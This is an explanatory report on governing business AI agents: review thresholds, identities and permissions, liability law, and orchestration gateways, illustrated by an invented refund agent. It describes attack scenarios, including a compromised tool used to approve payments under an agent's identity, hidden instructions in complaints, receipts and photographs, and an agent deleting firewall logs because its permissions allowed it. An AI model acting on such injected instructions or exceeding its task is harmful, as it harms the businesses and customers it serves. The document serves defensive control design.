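Scores can rank actions by risk, but the retailer can't use them to choose between a limit of £20 and one of £200. Where errors mainly cost money, a short calculation helps. Let *p* be the probability that the agent makes an error, *L* the loss from that error, *d* the share of errors that a reviewer detects, and *c* the cost of one review.

Without review, the expected loss per action is *pL*. With review, the company pays *c* and still bears the loss from the errors that the reviewer misses, which is (1 − *d*)*pL* on average. Review is worth its cost if:

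*c* + (1 − *d*)*pL* < *pL*

This simplifies to:

*c* < *p* · *d* · *L*

The right-hand side is the expected loss that one review prevents.

Suppose 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong, reviewers catch 70% of the errors, and each review costs £2 of an employee's time (all figures in this calculation are invented). If the company loses the full amount of a wrong refund, review saves money on refunds above £2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.7), or about £286. Reviewing the £35 kettle refund would cost £2 and prevent an expected loss of about 25p.

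The threshold depends heavily on the error rate. At the earlier example's error rates of 1% for missing parcels and 20% for damage, review is worth its cost for missing-parcel claims above £286 and damage claims above about £14. With a single limit of £50, employees would check many missing-parcel claims for little benefit, while the agent paid £40 damage claims that someone should have checked.

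The cost of review includes more than wages. Customers have to wait, and reviewers sometimes reject correct refunds. If these costs add 50p per case, the threshold for missing parcels rises from £286 to £357.

The threshold also depends on the detection rate, which can fall when reviewers are tired or see few errors. If reviewers catch only 35% of errors, the threshold doubles to about £571, so worse reviewers lead to more autonomy under the formula. That result is wrong for expensive actions, because the formula leaves out the option of keeping the task away from the agent.

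Suppose an employee can handle a claim from scratch for £8 and makes an error in 0.1% of cases. If reviewers catch 70% of the agent's errors, the cheapest arrangement is to let the agent act alone on refunds up to £286, require approval from there to £3,000, and give anything larger to the employee. Dayos uses these three arrangements. If reviewers catch only 35%, requiring approval is cheapest only between £571 and about £1,090. Poor review therefore strengthens the case for letting the agent handle small refunds alone and for giving large ones to the employee.

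### Where the average misleads

An average works well when errors are frequent, small and independent. It is much less useful for rare disasters, because the company cannot estimate their probability. For an error that would cost £100,000, review by the original reviewers saves money if the agent makes such an error more than once in 35,000 actions.

A clean record is weak evidence of an error rate that low. By a standard statistical rule, after *n* independent actions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. An agent with 3,000 clean actions might still make one error in 1,000, and at that rate each £2 review would prevent an expected loss of £70. The company would need about 105,000 clean actions to show that review was not worth its cost. Even then, a small retailer that could not survive a £100,000 loss would have good reason to keep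 paying for review.

If the retailer can recover 90% of a mistaken payment, it loses a tenth of the sum, and checking some payments afterwards may be enough. If it can recover nothing, a later audit may prevent another error but cannot undo the loss. Some irreversible harms, such as exposing customers' personal data, also have no obvious price to put into the formula.

Errors can also be correlated, meaning that they tend to happen together. If the agent issues 1,000 refunds a day and 1% go wrong independently, the retailer makes about ten wrong payments a day. Suppose instead that every refund is correct except on one day in a hundred, when a faulty policy update makes them all wrong. The average error rate is still 1%, but the retailer makes 1,000 wrong payments that day. At £40 each, it loses £40,000, even though each payment is well below the £286 limit.

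IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that leads later steps in a supply chain to order far too much or too little. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, has warned that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). A cap on the agent's total daily payments would limit such losses better than a cap on each payment. Checking even ten refunds a day would probably expose a fault that affected all of them, although those checks would count as a waste under the formula because it values each review separately.

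Fraud also makes past averages unreliable. Once dishonest customers discover that the agent pays missing-parcel claims below £286 without review, they have an incentive to claim £280. The error rate just below the limit then rises, which makes the limit too high.

### Low-risk tasks only, or wider use with controls

After setting limits, the company has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. IMDA leaves that judgement to each organisation and warns that some risk will always remain. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain took a stricter position in May 2026. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that would rule out both the refund agent, which moves money, and OCBC's system, which makes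 no decisions but reads clients' tax filings.

The agencies argue that agents may behave unexpectedly, that methods for testing them are immature, and that an attacker who takes control of an agent also gains its access. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity. In another scenario, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Installing a patch sounds routine, so a company that scored only the task and not the agent's access would miss the danger.

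Yet the same guidance also covers riskier work. The agencies tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, to require human approval before high-impact actions such as deleting critical records, and to increase autonomy gradually. Organisations would need little of this advice if their agents only ever did low-risk tasks. The agencies also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. Their advice makes most sense as a cautious starting point, though they do not say what evidence would justify going further.

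The argument for using agents more widely is that controls can limit the damage when an agent misbehaves. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll, which is a risky and sensitive task. Before each run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware keeps the salaries and bank details hidden from the agent and blocks any action outside the limits. If this works as described, a malfunctioning or compromised agent cannot pay out more than the ceiling. But Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, and its account includes no results from attempts to break the controls.

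The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a company can enforce its limits. Many apparently cannot yet, since only a third of the organisations in the survey for Cequence restricted their agents to least-privilege access. The retailer could make a reasonable case for its refund agent if the payment system capped total daily refunds, paid only the card used for the purchase, and let the agent open only the complaining customer's order. It would also need to afford losing the full daily amount every day that a fault might go unnoticed. If it cannot enforce those limits or afford that loss, it should follow the six agencies' advice and leave payments to its staff.

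Some work may not need an agent. IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some tasks better, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest simplifying or dropping low-value processes before automating them. A simple rule could refund every parcel the courier records as lost, leaving the agent only the claims that require judgement.

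## Giving agents identities, permissions and accountable owners

Once a retailer has decided what its refund agent may do, its systems have to enforce that decision. When a request reaches the order database or the payment system, that system has to establish which agent sent it (identification), check that the sender is genuine (authentication) and look up what the agent may do (authorisation). For employees, a username, a password and a set of access rights are usually enough. Companies are extending these methods to agents, but they don't fit agents perfectly.

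### Why an agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it an employee's login. Suppose the refund agent uses the login of a customer service manager who can also edit customer records and approve refunds of up to £1,000. The agent has all her permissions, though it needs few of them. If a £900 refund goes to a fraudster, the log shows the manager's login, and nobody can tell from it whether she or the agent made the payment. The retailer also can't block the agent's access without blocking hers. If she resigns, IT staff must either close her account, which stops the agent, or leave a former employee's account open.

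When several agents share a key, investigators cannot tell from the log which one an attacker is imitating, and replacing the key interrupts them all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that attackers can steal secret keys that are poorly protected, shared between agents or never changed. The agencies advise developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, which let it prove its identity to other systems.

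IMDA adds that records should show the capacity in which an agent acts. The refund agent might pay a £35 claim on its own authority and later look up an order for an employee. It uses the same identity for both, but an investigator would need to know that the employee requested the second action.

An agent with its own identity can still be misused. In the agencies' scenario of the compromised purchasing agent, the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the company takes longer to notice. How much harm the attacker can do depends on the agent's permissions.

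### From registration to removal

IMDA recommends that one central system issue each agent's identity and track its permissions. The refund agent's entry might list its purpose, its owner, its supplier, the systems it can reach and the date its access ends. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that companies regularly compare this register with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key missing from it.

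That denial matters because a register built from employees' declarations will miss undeclared agents. Nearly half the organisations in the survey for Cequence lacked a reliable inventory. If unregistered agents cannot reach the order database, their builders have to register them. This fails, however, when an employee runs an agent under their own login, because the database cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. Registration also has to be quick, or it will encourage employees to build unauthorised agents, a problem Gartner blames on overly strict controls.

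Each agent then needs an owner. IMDA would accept a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A named person seems best, because members of a department can each assume that a colleague is checking, and a supervising agent needs an owner itself. The retailer should also transfer ownership when that person changes jobs.

The agent's permissions should be narrow and temporary. IMDA recommends least privilege by default, authorisations limited to a set time or session, and a defined way to request more. For the cracked kettle, the agent might receive a credential that opens one order and allows one refund of up to £35 to the original card within ten minutes. A thief could do little with that credential except refund the customer, but could do far more with a permanent key to the payment system.

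When the retailer retires the agent, it has to revoke the agent's keys, close its accounts in every connected system and cancel any scheduled jobs. It should keep the logs, because a customer may complain months later. Expiry dates are a backup if someone forgets a step.

Much of the technology for this already exists. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, lists standards that companies could adapt. The table adds ways a company could apply them to the refund agent.

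| Standard | What it does | Possible use for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Issues cryptographic identities to running software | Proves that a request comes from the agent |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Closes the agent's accounts when the retailer retires it |
| OpenID Connect | Conveys information about authentication and consent | Shows which employee the agent is working for |
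| OAuth | Issues tokens that grant access | Lets the agent open one customer's order |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools and data, with OAuth as the main way of authorising access | Links the agent to the order database |
| Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) | Applies rules based on attributes, and can change them when an event occurs | Lowers the payment limit during a fraud alert |

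Companies can also buy identity systems adapted to agents, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Alibaba Cloud's Agent ID Guard, both cited by IMDA. There is still no tested method for combining the standards. NIST's paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which would include a shopping assistant that claims a refund for a customer.

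### Authority that comes from a person

IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than their own. Otherwise, an employee who cannot open a salary file could have an agent open it.

The rule does not cover permissions that an agent already has because of its role. An agent with broad access can become what security specialists call a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights uses to do what they could not do directly. In the scenario where an agent deletes firewall logs, the request comes from a user outside the privileged IT group, and the agent's own permissions let it comply. To prevent this, the company can check both sets of permissions on every request:

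*allowed actions* = *agent's permissions* ∩ *requester's permissions*

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. If the agent may refund up to £200 and a junior employee up to £50, the agent can refund up to £50 when working for that employee and up to £200 when working for a manager with a £1,000 limit.

If the retailer applied this formula to customers, the refund agent could never pay anyone, because a customer has no right to take money from the retailer's account. The agent's authority has to come from the retailer, through the manager who sets its limits. IMDA's rule applies to her, so she should not be able to give the agent a £5,000 limit when her own is £1,000. The customer's identity only determines which order the agent may open.

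An agent with the same refund limit as the manager can still have more power in practice, because she might approve 30 refunds in a day while the agent could pay 3,000. This is another reason to cap the agent's daily total.

### Agents that serve many people

Identity systems typically assume that each login belongs to one individual, which causes problems when an agent serves people with different rights. Checking the permissions of both the agent and the person asking works well for a database search, but it does not cover information stored in the agent's memory. If a manager asks about a fraud investigation and the agent stores the answer, a junior employee might later obtain it without the agent reopening the restricted file. To prevent this, the company would have to keep separate memories for the two users or apply access rules to each stored item.

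An agent can also reveal restricted information by combining data that a user is allowed to see. For example, an employee may be allowed to see the size and average pay of each team, but not individual salaries. If a team of five averages £40,000 and the remaining four average £38,000 after one person leaves, an agent can work out that the leaver earned £48,000. Rules about individual records cannot catch this, because the employee was entitled to see every figure the agent used. In their NIST paper, Booth and colleagues treat it as an open question how a company can decide whether a user may see an answer assembled from several sources.

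### Agents that create other agents

Some agents start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. After a warehouse fire, for example, the refund agent might start 20 of them to process claims. IMDA advises that authorisations should be non-transferable, which implies that the refund agent should not pass its own credential to them. Instead, the central system could issue each sub-agent a narrower credential that expires when its task ends. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also forbid agents to change their own privileges. They would let agents delegate without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and a record of the whole delegation chain.

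Requiring that no sub-agent has more authority than the agent that created it works for reading data but not for spending money. If the refund agent may pay out £2,000 a day and gives all 20 sub-agents the same limit, each one complies with the rule, yet together they can pay out £40,000 a day. The payment system has to count their refunds against one shared limit. SPIFFE could identify each sub-agent and SCIM could remove it afterwards, but someone still has to decide how much authority each one should inherit.

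### Permissions that change during the work

IMDA observes that authorisation systems typically use fixed permissions, while agents in complex settings may need permissions that vary with the context, risk and task. The six agencies illustrate the danger of relying on an outdated check with a customer support agent that checks its permissions at start-up and then uses the stored result. In their example, an attacker compromises a scheduling component, uses the agent to reach sensitive account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking permissions again on every request, a task for the orchestration layer.

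A fresh permission check only helps if someone has written a rule that fits the situation. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. NGAC can update permissions when an event occurs, but the company must still decide which events trigger an update and what the new limits are.

The best available approach seems to be to give agents narrow permissions and a way to request more, as long as the agent does not supply the evidence for its own request. If the refund agent can get a higher limit for missing parcels, the courier's record should be used to confirm that the parcel is missing. If the agent's reading of the complaint were enough, a customer could raise the limit by writing a persuasive message.

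### Terminal 3's payroll credential

For Terminal 3's payroll agent, a single credential contains most of these restrictions. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation valid only for that pay cycle. It specifies which employee records the agent can access, the government-mandated contribution rates, and the expense rules, including eligible categories and daily limits. It also caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a buffer.

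The agent works with reference codes instead of the personal data, which is held in Terminal 3's secure hardware. The hardware checks every action against the credential and records blocked attempts in a tamper-proof log.

Suppose base salaries total HK$2 million and the buffer is 5%, so the ceiling is HK$2.1 million. If the correct payroll, including expenses, is HK$2.04 million, an error that overpays someone by HK$80,000 would bring the total to HK$2.12 million, and the hardware would block the transfer. An overpayment of HK$40,000 would go through. A smaller buffer would catch more errors but also block more legitimate payrolls in months with high expenses.

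The credential limits the agent's authority but doesn't ensure that each payment is correct. If a receipt contains hidden instructions to reimburse a holiday, the hardware should block the payment because holidays are not an eligible category. A forged taxi receipt below the cap could still pass. If the director mistakenly adds a zero to the ceiling, the hardware will enforce the wrong number, so a second person should probably approve the credential before the run.

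Payroll suits this method unusually well because the company knows beforehand whom it will pay and roughly how much. The retailer cannot list recipients in advance because it does not know who will complain, but it could still issue a daily credential with a total limit and a rule that money goes only to the card used for the purchase.

### Dividing responsibility inside the company

Terminal 3's credential records who authorised a payroll run. The company also needs people who answer for the choice of task, the design of the agent and the quality of its work. PwC Singapore divides these duties for a system of three agents that draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports, as IMDA describes:

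- **The use-case owner** confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for adequate human oversight.
- **The technology risk team** helps assess the risks and advises on controls, access rights and data sources.
- **The builders**, an internal group called the AI Factory, design and maintain the system, monitor changes to the underlying model and manage updates.
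- **The reviewers**, who are users or subject specialists, check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

The risk team only advises, so the owner cannot avoid blame by pointing to the team's assessment. Making the builders responsible for model changes is also sensible, because a report writer may be unable to tell that a supplier has altered the model.

The arrangement is easier for PwC than it would be for the retailer, because someone at PwC reviews every draft before use. When the retailer's agent pays a £35 refund on its own, no reviewer shares responsibility. The head of customer service, as use-case owner, would have to answer for that payment and arrange audits of similar ones. IMDA reports no incident that tested PwC's division of duties.

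Companies also need to define the specific powers of these roles. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what triggers their intervention and where they escalate problems. The retailer might record that the duty manager can stop all payments if refunds exceed £5,000 in a day, and must then call the head of payments.

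### Who answers in law

Britain's CMA has ruled out blaming the software as an excuse under consumer law when a company's agent harms a customer. In a Canadian case, a company tried that excuse against a customer's claim.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount. Air Canada refused, although it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

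In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including its chatbot's answers, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure its statements were accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

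The Moffatt v. Air Canada ruling has received more attention than its legal weight warrants. It came from an online tribunal that hears certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. But its conclusion was hardly radical, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

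California has put a similar principle into law. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the ban took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

The EU AI Act gives deployers duties that apply before anything goes wrong. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. Deployers' main duties concern high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, and a refund agent probably falls outside that category.

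*Article 26* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

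These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already in service on those dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030.

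The EU AI Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains that providers must design customer-facing agents so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A retailer that builds its own refund agent for EU customers would have to include a notice that the agent is AI.

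### What a supplier's contract can change

A retailer that buys its agent may be able to recover losses from the supplier, depending on the contract. IMDA advises companies to clarify who is responsible for what, particularly for security, performance guarantees and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain.

A contract between a retailer and its AI agent's supplier divides losses between the two companies. Suppose the supplier's faulty update causes 1,000 wrong refunds of £40 each, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, or £12,000. The retailer bears the other £28,000, even if the supplier admits fault. If the agent instead refuses 1,000 valid claims, customers can still pursue the retailer, because they never agreed to its contract with the supplier.

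The retailer also needs evidence that the supplier was at fault. IMDA recommends asking suppliers for logs of tool calls and access, narrowly scoped keys and a separate identity token for each agent. If a supplier cannot provide these, the retailer can choose another product, build its own or withhold sensitive data. MSD limits its exposure by restricting agents embedded in a supplier's software to that software by default, because the supplier may not have tested them across other companies' systems.

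### Questions the law leaves open

The law is fairly settled that a company cannot treat its agent as a separate party to blame, but much less clear on how careful the company must be. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the ruling offers little guidance on how much testing and monitoring counts as reasonable care. The case also concerned wrong information, whereas an agent can pay the wrong person or cancel an order. A retailer that tightly limits its agent's permissions and keeps good records might persuade a court that it was not negligent, even if the agent made a costly mistake.

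Strict liability would remove that argument, since it does not depend on carelessness. Smith notes in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective AI systems from late 2026. Courts will have to decide when an agent's bad decision amounts to a defect.

Under California's statute, a defendant cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously but can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. These arguments may be hard to separate because an agent chooses its own steps. A company that gave its agent broad permissions should find the second argument harder to make, since it could have foreseen that the agent might use them.

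The tribunal in Moffatt also did not decide how far a company can limit its liability through its terms with customers, because Air Canada relied on its published conditions but never produced the relevant part. In the EU, companies will need to know what counts as a significant change in a system's design. If replacing the underlying model counts, a high-risk agent in service before December 2027 could come under the new duties at its next model upgrade.

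## How an orchestration layer directs and limits agents

The permissions in a company's register take effect only if software checks them each time an agent tries to act. The orchestration layer makes these checks. It also passes work between agents, connects them to tools and records what they do.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose the retailer has replaced its refund agent with a small team of agents. When the customer with the cracked £35 kettle writes in, the layer passes the message to a supervisor agent. The supervisor has one specialist find the order and another assess the photograph. It then gives their findings to a payment specialist, which proposes refunding £35 to the card used for the purchase.

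The proposal is a form with fixed fields for the order, the amount and the card. IMDA recommends structured messages between agents because free text can carry unintended instructions from one agent to the next. A customer who hides an instruction in a complaint might still influence the amount, but the form has no field that could pass the instruction to the next agent.

The payment specialist cannot pay anyone itself. It sends the form to a gateway, which holds the key to the payment system and applies a rule such as this one (the limits are invented):

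```
to decide on a refund request:
    agent = identify(request.credential)
    order = look_up(request.order_number)
    limit = £200 if courier_lost(order), otherwise £50

    if agent is unknown or may not refund            -> DENY
    if request.card is not order.card                -> DENY
    if request.amount > order.paid - order.refunded  -> DENY
    if request.amount > limit                        -> ASK
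    if manipulation_score(customer_message) > 0.8    -> ASK
    if reserve(request.amount, daily_budget) fails   -> ASK
    otherwise                                        -> ALLOW
```

The gateway works down the list and stops at the first line that applies. ASK sends the request to an employee, and a failed lookup counts as DENY. The kettle refund passes every line, so the gateway pays it. An £80 claim for a broken toaster would go to an employee. The gateway would deny a request to send the £35 to a new card, however good the customer's reason.

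The higher limit depends on the courier's record, not on the agent's description of the claim. The budget line has to check the day's total and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, two agents working at the same time could both spend the same remaining £40.

If an employee approves the toaster refund, the gateway should look up the order again before paying, because another agent may have already refunded it. The approval should cover only the amount and card that the employee saw. The layer then logs the request, the decision, the line that produced the decision, and the payment system's reply. Without that reply, the log might show only that the agent told the customer the money was on its way.

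### Sequential, supervisor and swarm arrangements

The refund team has a supervisor, one of three common patterns that IMDA describes. The other two are the sequential pattern and the swarm. In the sequential pattern, agents work in a fixed order and each one's output becomes the next one's input. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks directly to one another.

Running agents in a fixed sequence suits work whose steps the company already knows, and it makes faults fairly easy to locate. PwC Singapore's three report-drafting agents mostly work this way, but they return to earlier steps when a draft needs more research. However, mistakes can pass from one agent to the next. If each of four agents is right 97% of the time and none corrects the others, the whole sequence is right only about 89% of the time.

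A supervisor agent can adapt the plan to the case, which helps when a customer complains about a broken kettle, a late parcel and a double charge in one message. But the specialist agents rely on the supervisor's interpretation of that message, so if it overlooks the double charge, none of them will investigate the problem.

IMDA suggests swarms for open-ended work such as brainstorming. They seem a poor choice for refunds, because two agents could handle the same claim and neither would have all the relevant information. Agents with different goals can also work against each other. In IMDA's example, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold.

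For governance, the main attraction of using several agents is that each can have narrower permissions. The specialist that examines the photograph has no access to payments, so if a stranger's photograph contains hidden instructions to pay £500, the specialist cannot make the payment. It could still wrongly report a crack, so splitting the work limits the damage but does not make the assessment more reliable. More agents also mean more handovers, and IMDA warns that a group can behave in ways that tests of each agent alone would not predict.

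### Rules in code and rules in prompts

A £50 limit in the agent's instructions is weaker than one at the gateway because the model reads it alongside the customer's messages, which also influence what the model does next. The gateway's check only compares the amount with the limit, so the wording of a message can't change the result.

Another reason IMDA prefers fixed rules at system level is that they apply to every user in the same way, whereas safeguards in prompts tend to vary between users. If a task must follow a set procedure, IMDA advises building the sequence into the workflow instead of asking the agent to follow it.

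Code can check only what the company can define precisely, so it cannot distinguish a crack from a shadow or recognise every attempt at manipulation. IMDA accepts that a model may be the better safeguard where fixed rules cannot capture the risk, as with harmful content. However, a message that manipulates the agent may also get past the checking model. The refund rule limits this problem because the manipulation score can make the outcome stricter but never more lenient. If the checking model misses an attack, the limits on the card, the amount and the daily total still apply.

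Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, combines both kinds of check in TracyAI, which answers security questionnaires for a large financial institution in Hong Kong. Early versions drew on expired documents, so the developers labelled each document with its version and expiry date and had the system select only current ones, instead of telling the agent to watch for old dates. It is harder to define whether an answer follows from the evidence, so a second model criticises each draft, and numerical scores measure how well the draft matches the sources. If a draft still fails after three rounds, the system stops.

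According to IMDA, TracyAI cut the time for a job from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. IMDA does not report how many wrong answers passed both checks.

### The Model Context Protocol as a checkpoint

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers the agent a set of actions and passes the agent's calls to the system that carries them out. Since the calls go through the server, a company can check them there. IMDA suggests using this point to filter sensitive data, log every interaction and restrict agents to a list of trusted servers. For instance, the server for the order database could remove card numbers before an order reaches the agent.

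The company has to write these rules because the protocol does not supply them. The rules also do not stop an agent from reaching the same database by another route, such as a command line. IMDA warns that an untrusted server can itself contain code that steals data.

Some commercial products already control agents' connections to external tools. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has rules that allow each external tool, block it or require permission to use it, and it runs a trust check when someone connects a new server. It can also require fresh approval when a previously approved command changes, for example if a command that downloads a documentation page is later extended to write a file. A control that checked only the start of the command would allow the extended version.

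There is some experimental evidence that a check at this point works. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), AI agents arranged group meals and trips, each acting for a different person. One person in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Another person's agent usually placed the order, often too early. Across four models, the request had been sent to the ordering agent in at least 94% of completed orders, but that agent had it in view when it ordered in only 47–67%.

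The researchers then reran the failed episodes with a new rule in the MCP server that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns with no changes. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference.

In a separate test, Paliskara and colleagues put rules against early checkout and overriding other agents in a file that the agents read. The teams improved but still did much worse than a single agent serving everyone. The two tests used different sets of episodes, so they don't show exactly how much better the coded rule was. Its advantage is plausible, though, because an agent can't act on a message it hasn't read, even if its instructions tell it to be careful.

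### Where to keep the rules

Most companies will have multiple agents and rules, and must decide where to keep the rules. One option is a single policy engine for the whole company, which Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*. They work for SuperAgentX AI, which has an interest in promoting this approach.

In UPA, every request states who is acting, what they want to do, to which resource and in what context. The engine finds all the rules that match. A refusal overrides a requirement for human approval, which overrides a permission. If no rule matches, the engine refuses the request. A rule can also attach duties, such as recording the action or removing personal data, and the action fails if a mandatory duty fails.

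The same agent can have more freedom to stop an operation than to restart it. In one example, an agent at a gas terminal may stop a transfer when a validated sensor detects a leak, but a control-room supervisor must approve the restart.

The engine is fast enough for refunds. Raghav and colleagues measured a median decision time of about 3 milliseconds with 1,000 rules and 17 milliseconds with 5,000. The extra duties can take much longer, and one tool for removing personal data added about 2.4 seconds. On the team's own benchmark of 1,400 scenarios, the engine made the right decision 94.1% of the time and the wrong one in roughly 80 scenarios. A retailer would need to know how many of those errors allowed something the rules should have stopped.

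Plain-language requests create a further weakness. The prototype uses a language model to translate a sentence such as "read customer data in the sales database" into a formal action, which Raghav and colleagues demonstrate with one test case. If the model picks the wrong action, the engine will apply the wrong rule even though the engine itself is working correctly. The refund team avoids this problem because its payment form already has fixed fields.

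In *Knowledge Activation*, Bakal (2026) proposes attaching rules to individual skills instead. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads when it meets a matching task. Bakal, who works at Yahoo, cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents in which only 14.5% set out governance or security constraints. The proposed skills would include such constraints, as well as scripts called validators that check conditions before, during and after the work. A skill for releasing software might confirm that the new version has passed its tests, send it 5% of the traffic, and roll it back if errors rise.

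This arrangement lets the people who understand a task write its checks. Bakal also ties autonomy to validators. An agent can use a skill alone if the validator scripts cover it fully, but it needs human oversight for whatever they leave unchecked. This is a reasonable starting point, although the coverage depends on the quality of the scripts, and a script protects the company only if the agent cannot skip it.

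Bakal claims that a workflow built from such skills is safe by construction because it inherits all their validators. This is harder to accept. Suppose one skill can refund up to £50 and another can issue up to £50 in store credit. An agent that uses both could give a customer £100 for a £50 toaster without failing either check. Somebody has to write a separate rule, outside both skills, to limit the combined total.

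Yahoo has deployed 87 skills under Bakal's framework, and in a survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. The survey measured their experience of the tools, not whether the validators prevented any harm.

In *The Agentic Company OS*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) propose keeping policies in the same text files that agents and employees read for their work. When a manager changes the refund policy, the agents see the change the next time they read the file, and the version history shows who made it. They concede that a policy in a file cannot restrain a model that ignores it or has been manipulated by an attacker.

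One position paper proposes that a single component make all the calls to outside systems, with ordinary code in that component checking how much autonomy the running skill has. The code reads a locked copy of the policy, so an agent cannot give itself more freedom by editing the file. The check covers which skill is running but not the contents of the request. As described, it would let an authorised refund skill pay out £350 for a £35 kettle. Nobody has yet compared the proposal with the alternatives.

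A company can also confine a supplier's agent to the supplier's own product without knowing how the agent works. The agent then cannot complete a task that involves another system, and the company still relies on the supplier's controls inside the product.

A large company will probably need to combine these designs. The retailer could use a central engine to check identities and track total spending, attach the details of photograph checks to a skill, and keep the reasons for its refund policy in a file. It would confine any agent it cannot inspect. The central engine seems the most important for payments, because only it can track spending across all the agents.

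### MSD's gateway requirement

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, combines central enforcement with confinement. It uses agents for work such as preparing clinical trial protocols and reviewing documents. Its five levels of agency take account of what an agent can do, what data it sees and how closely people oversee it.

MSD does not consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels of autonomy, so it wants policy enforcement at its gateway before enabling those levels. This order makes sense because monitoring may reveal a bad action only after the agent has taken it, and a company that grants autonomy first will have to add controls to agents its staff already depend on.

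A gateway cannot check calls that a supplier's agent makes entirely within the supplier's product. By default, MSD confines such agents to those products, which at least limits what an unchecked agent can reach.

MSD was still building the enforcement layer when IMDA published the case, so the account describes a plan and gives no results, such as how many actions the gateway blocked or how often it blocked legitimate work.

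### How responsibility gets lost in a team

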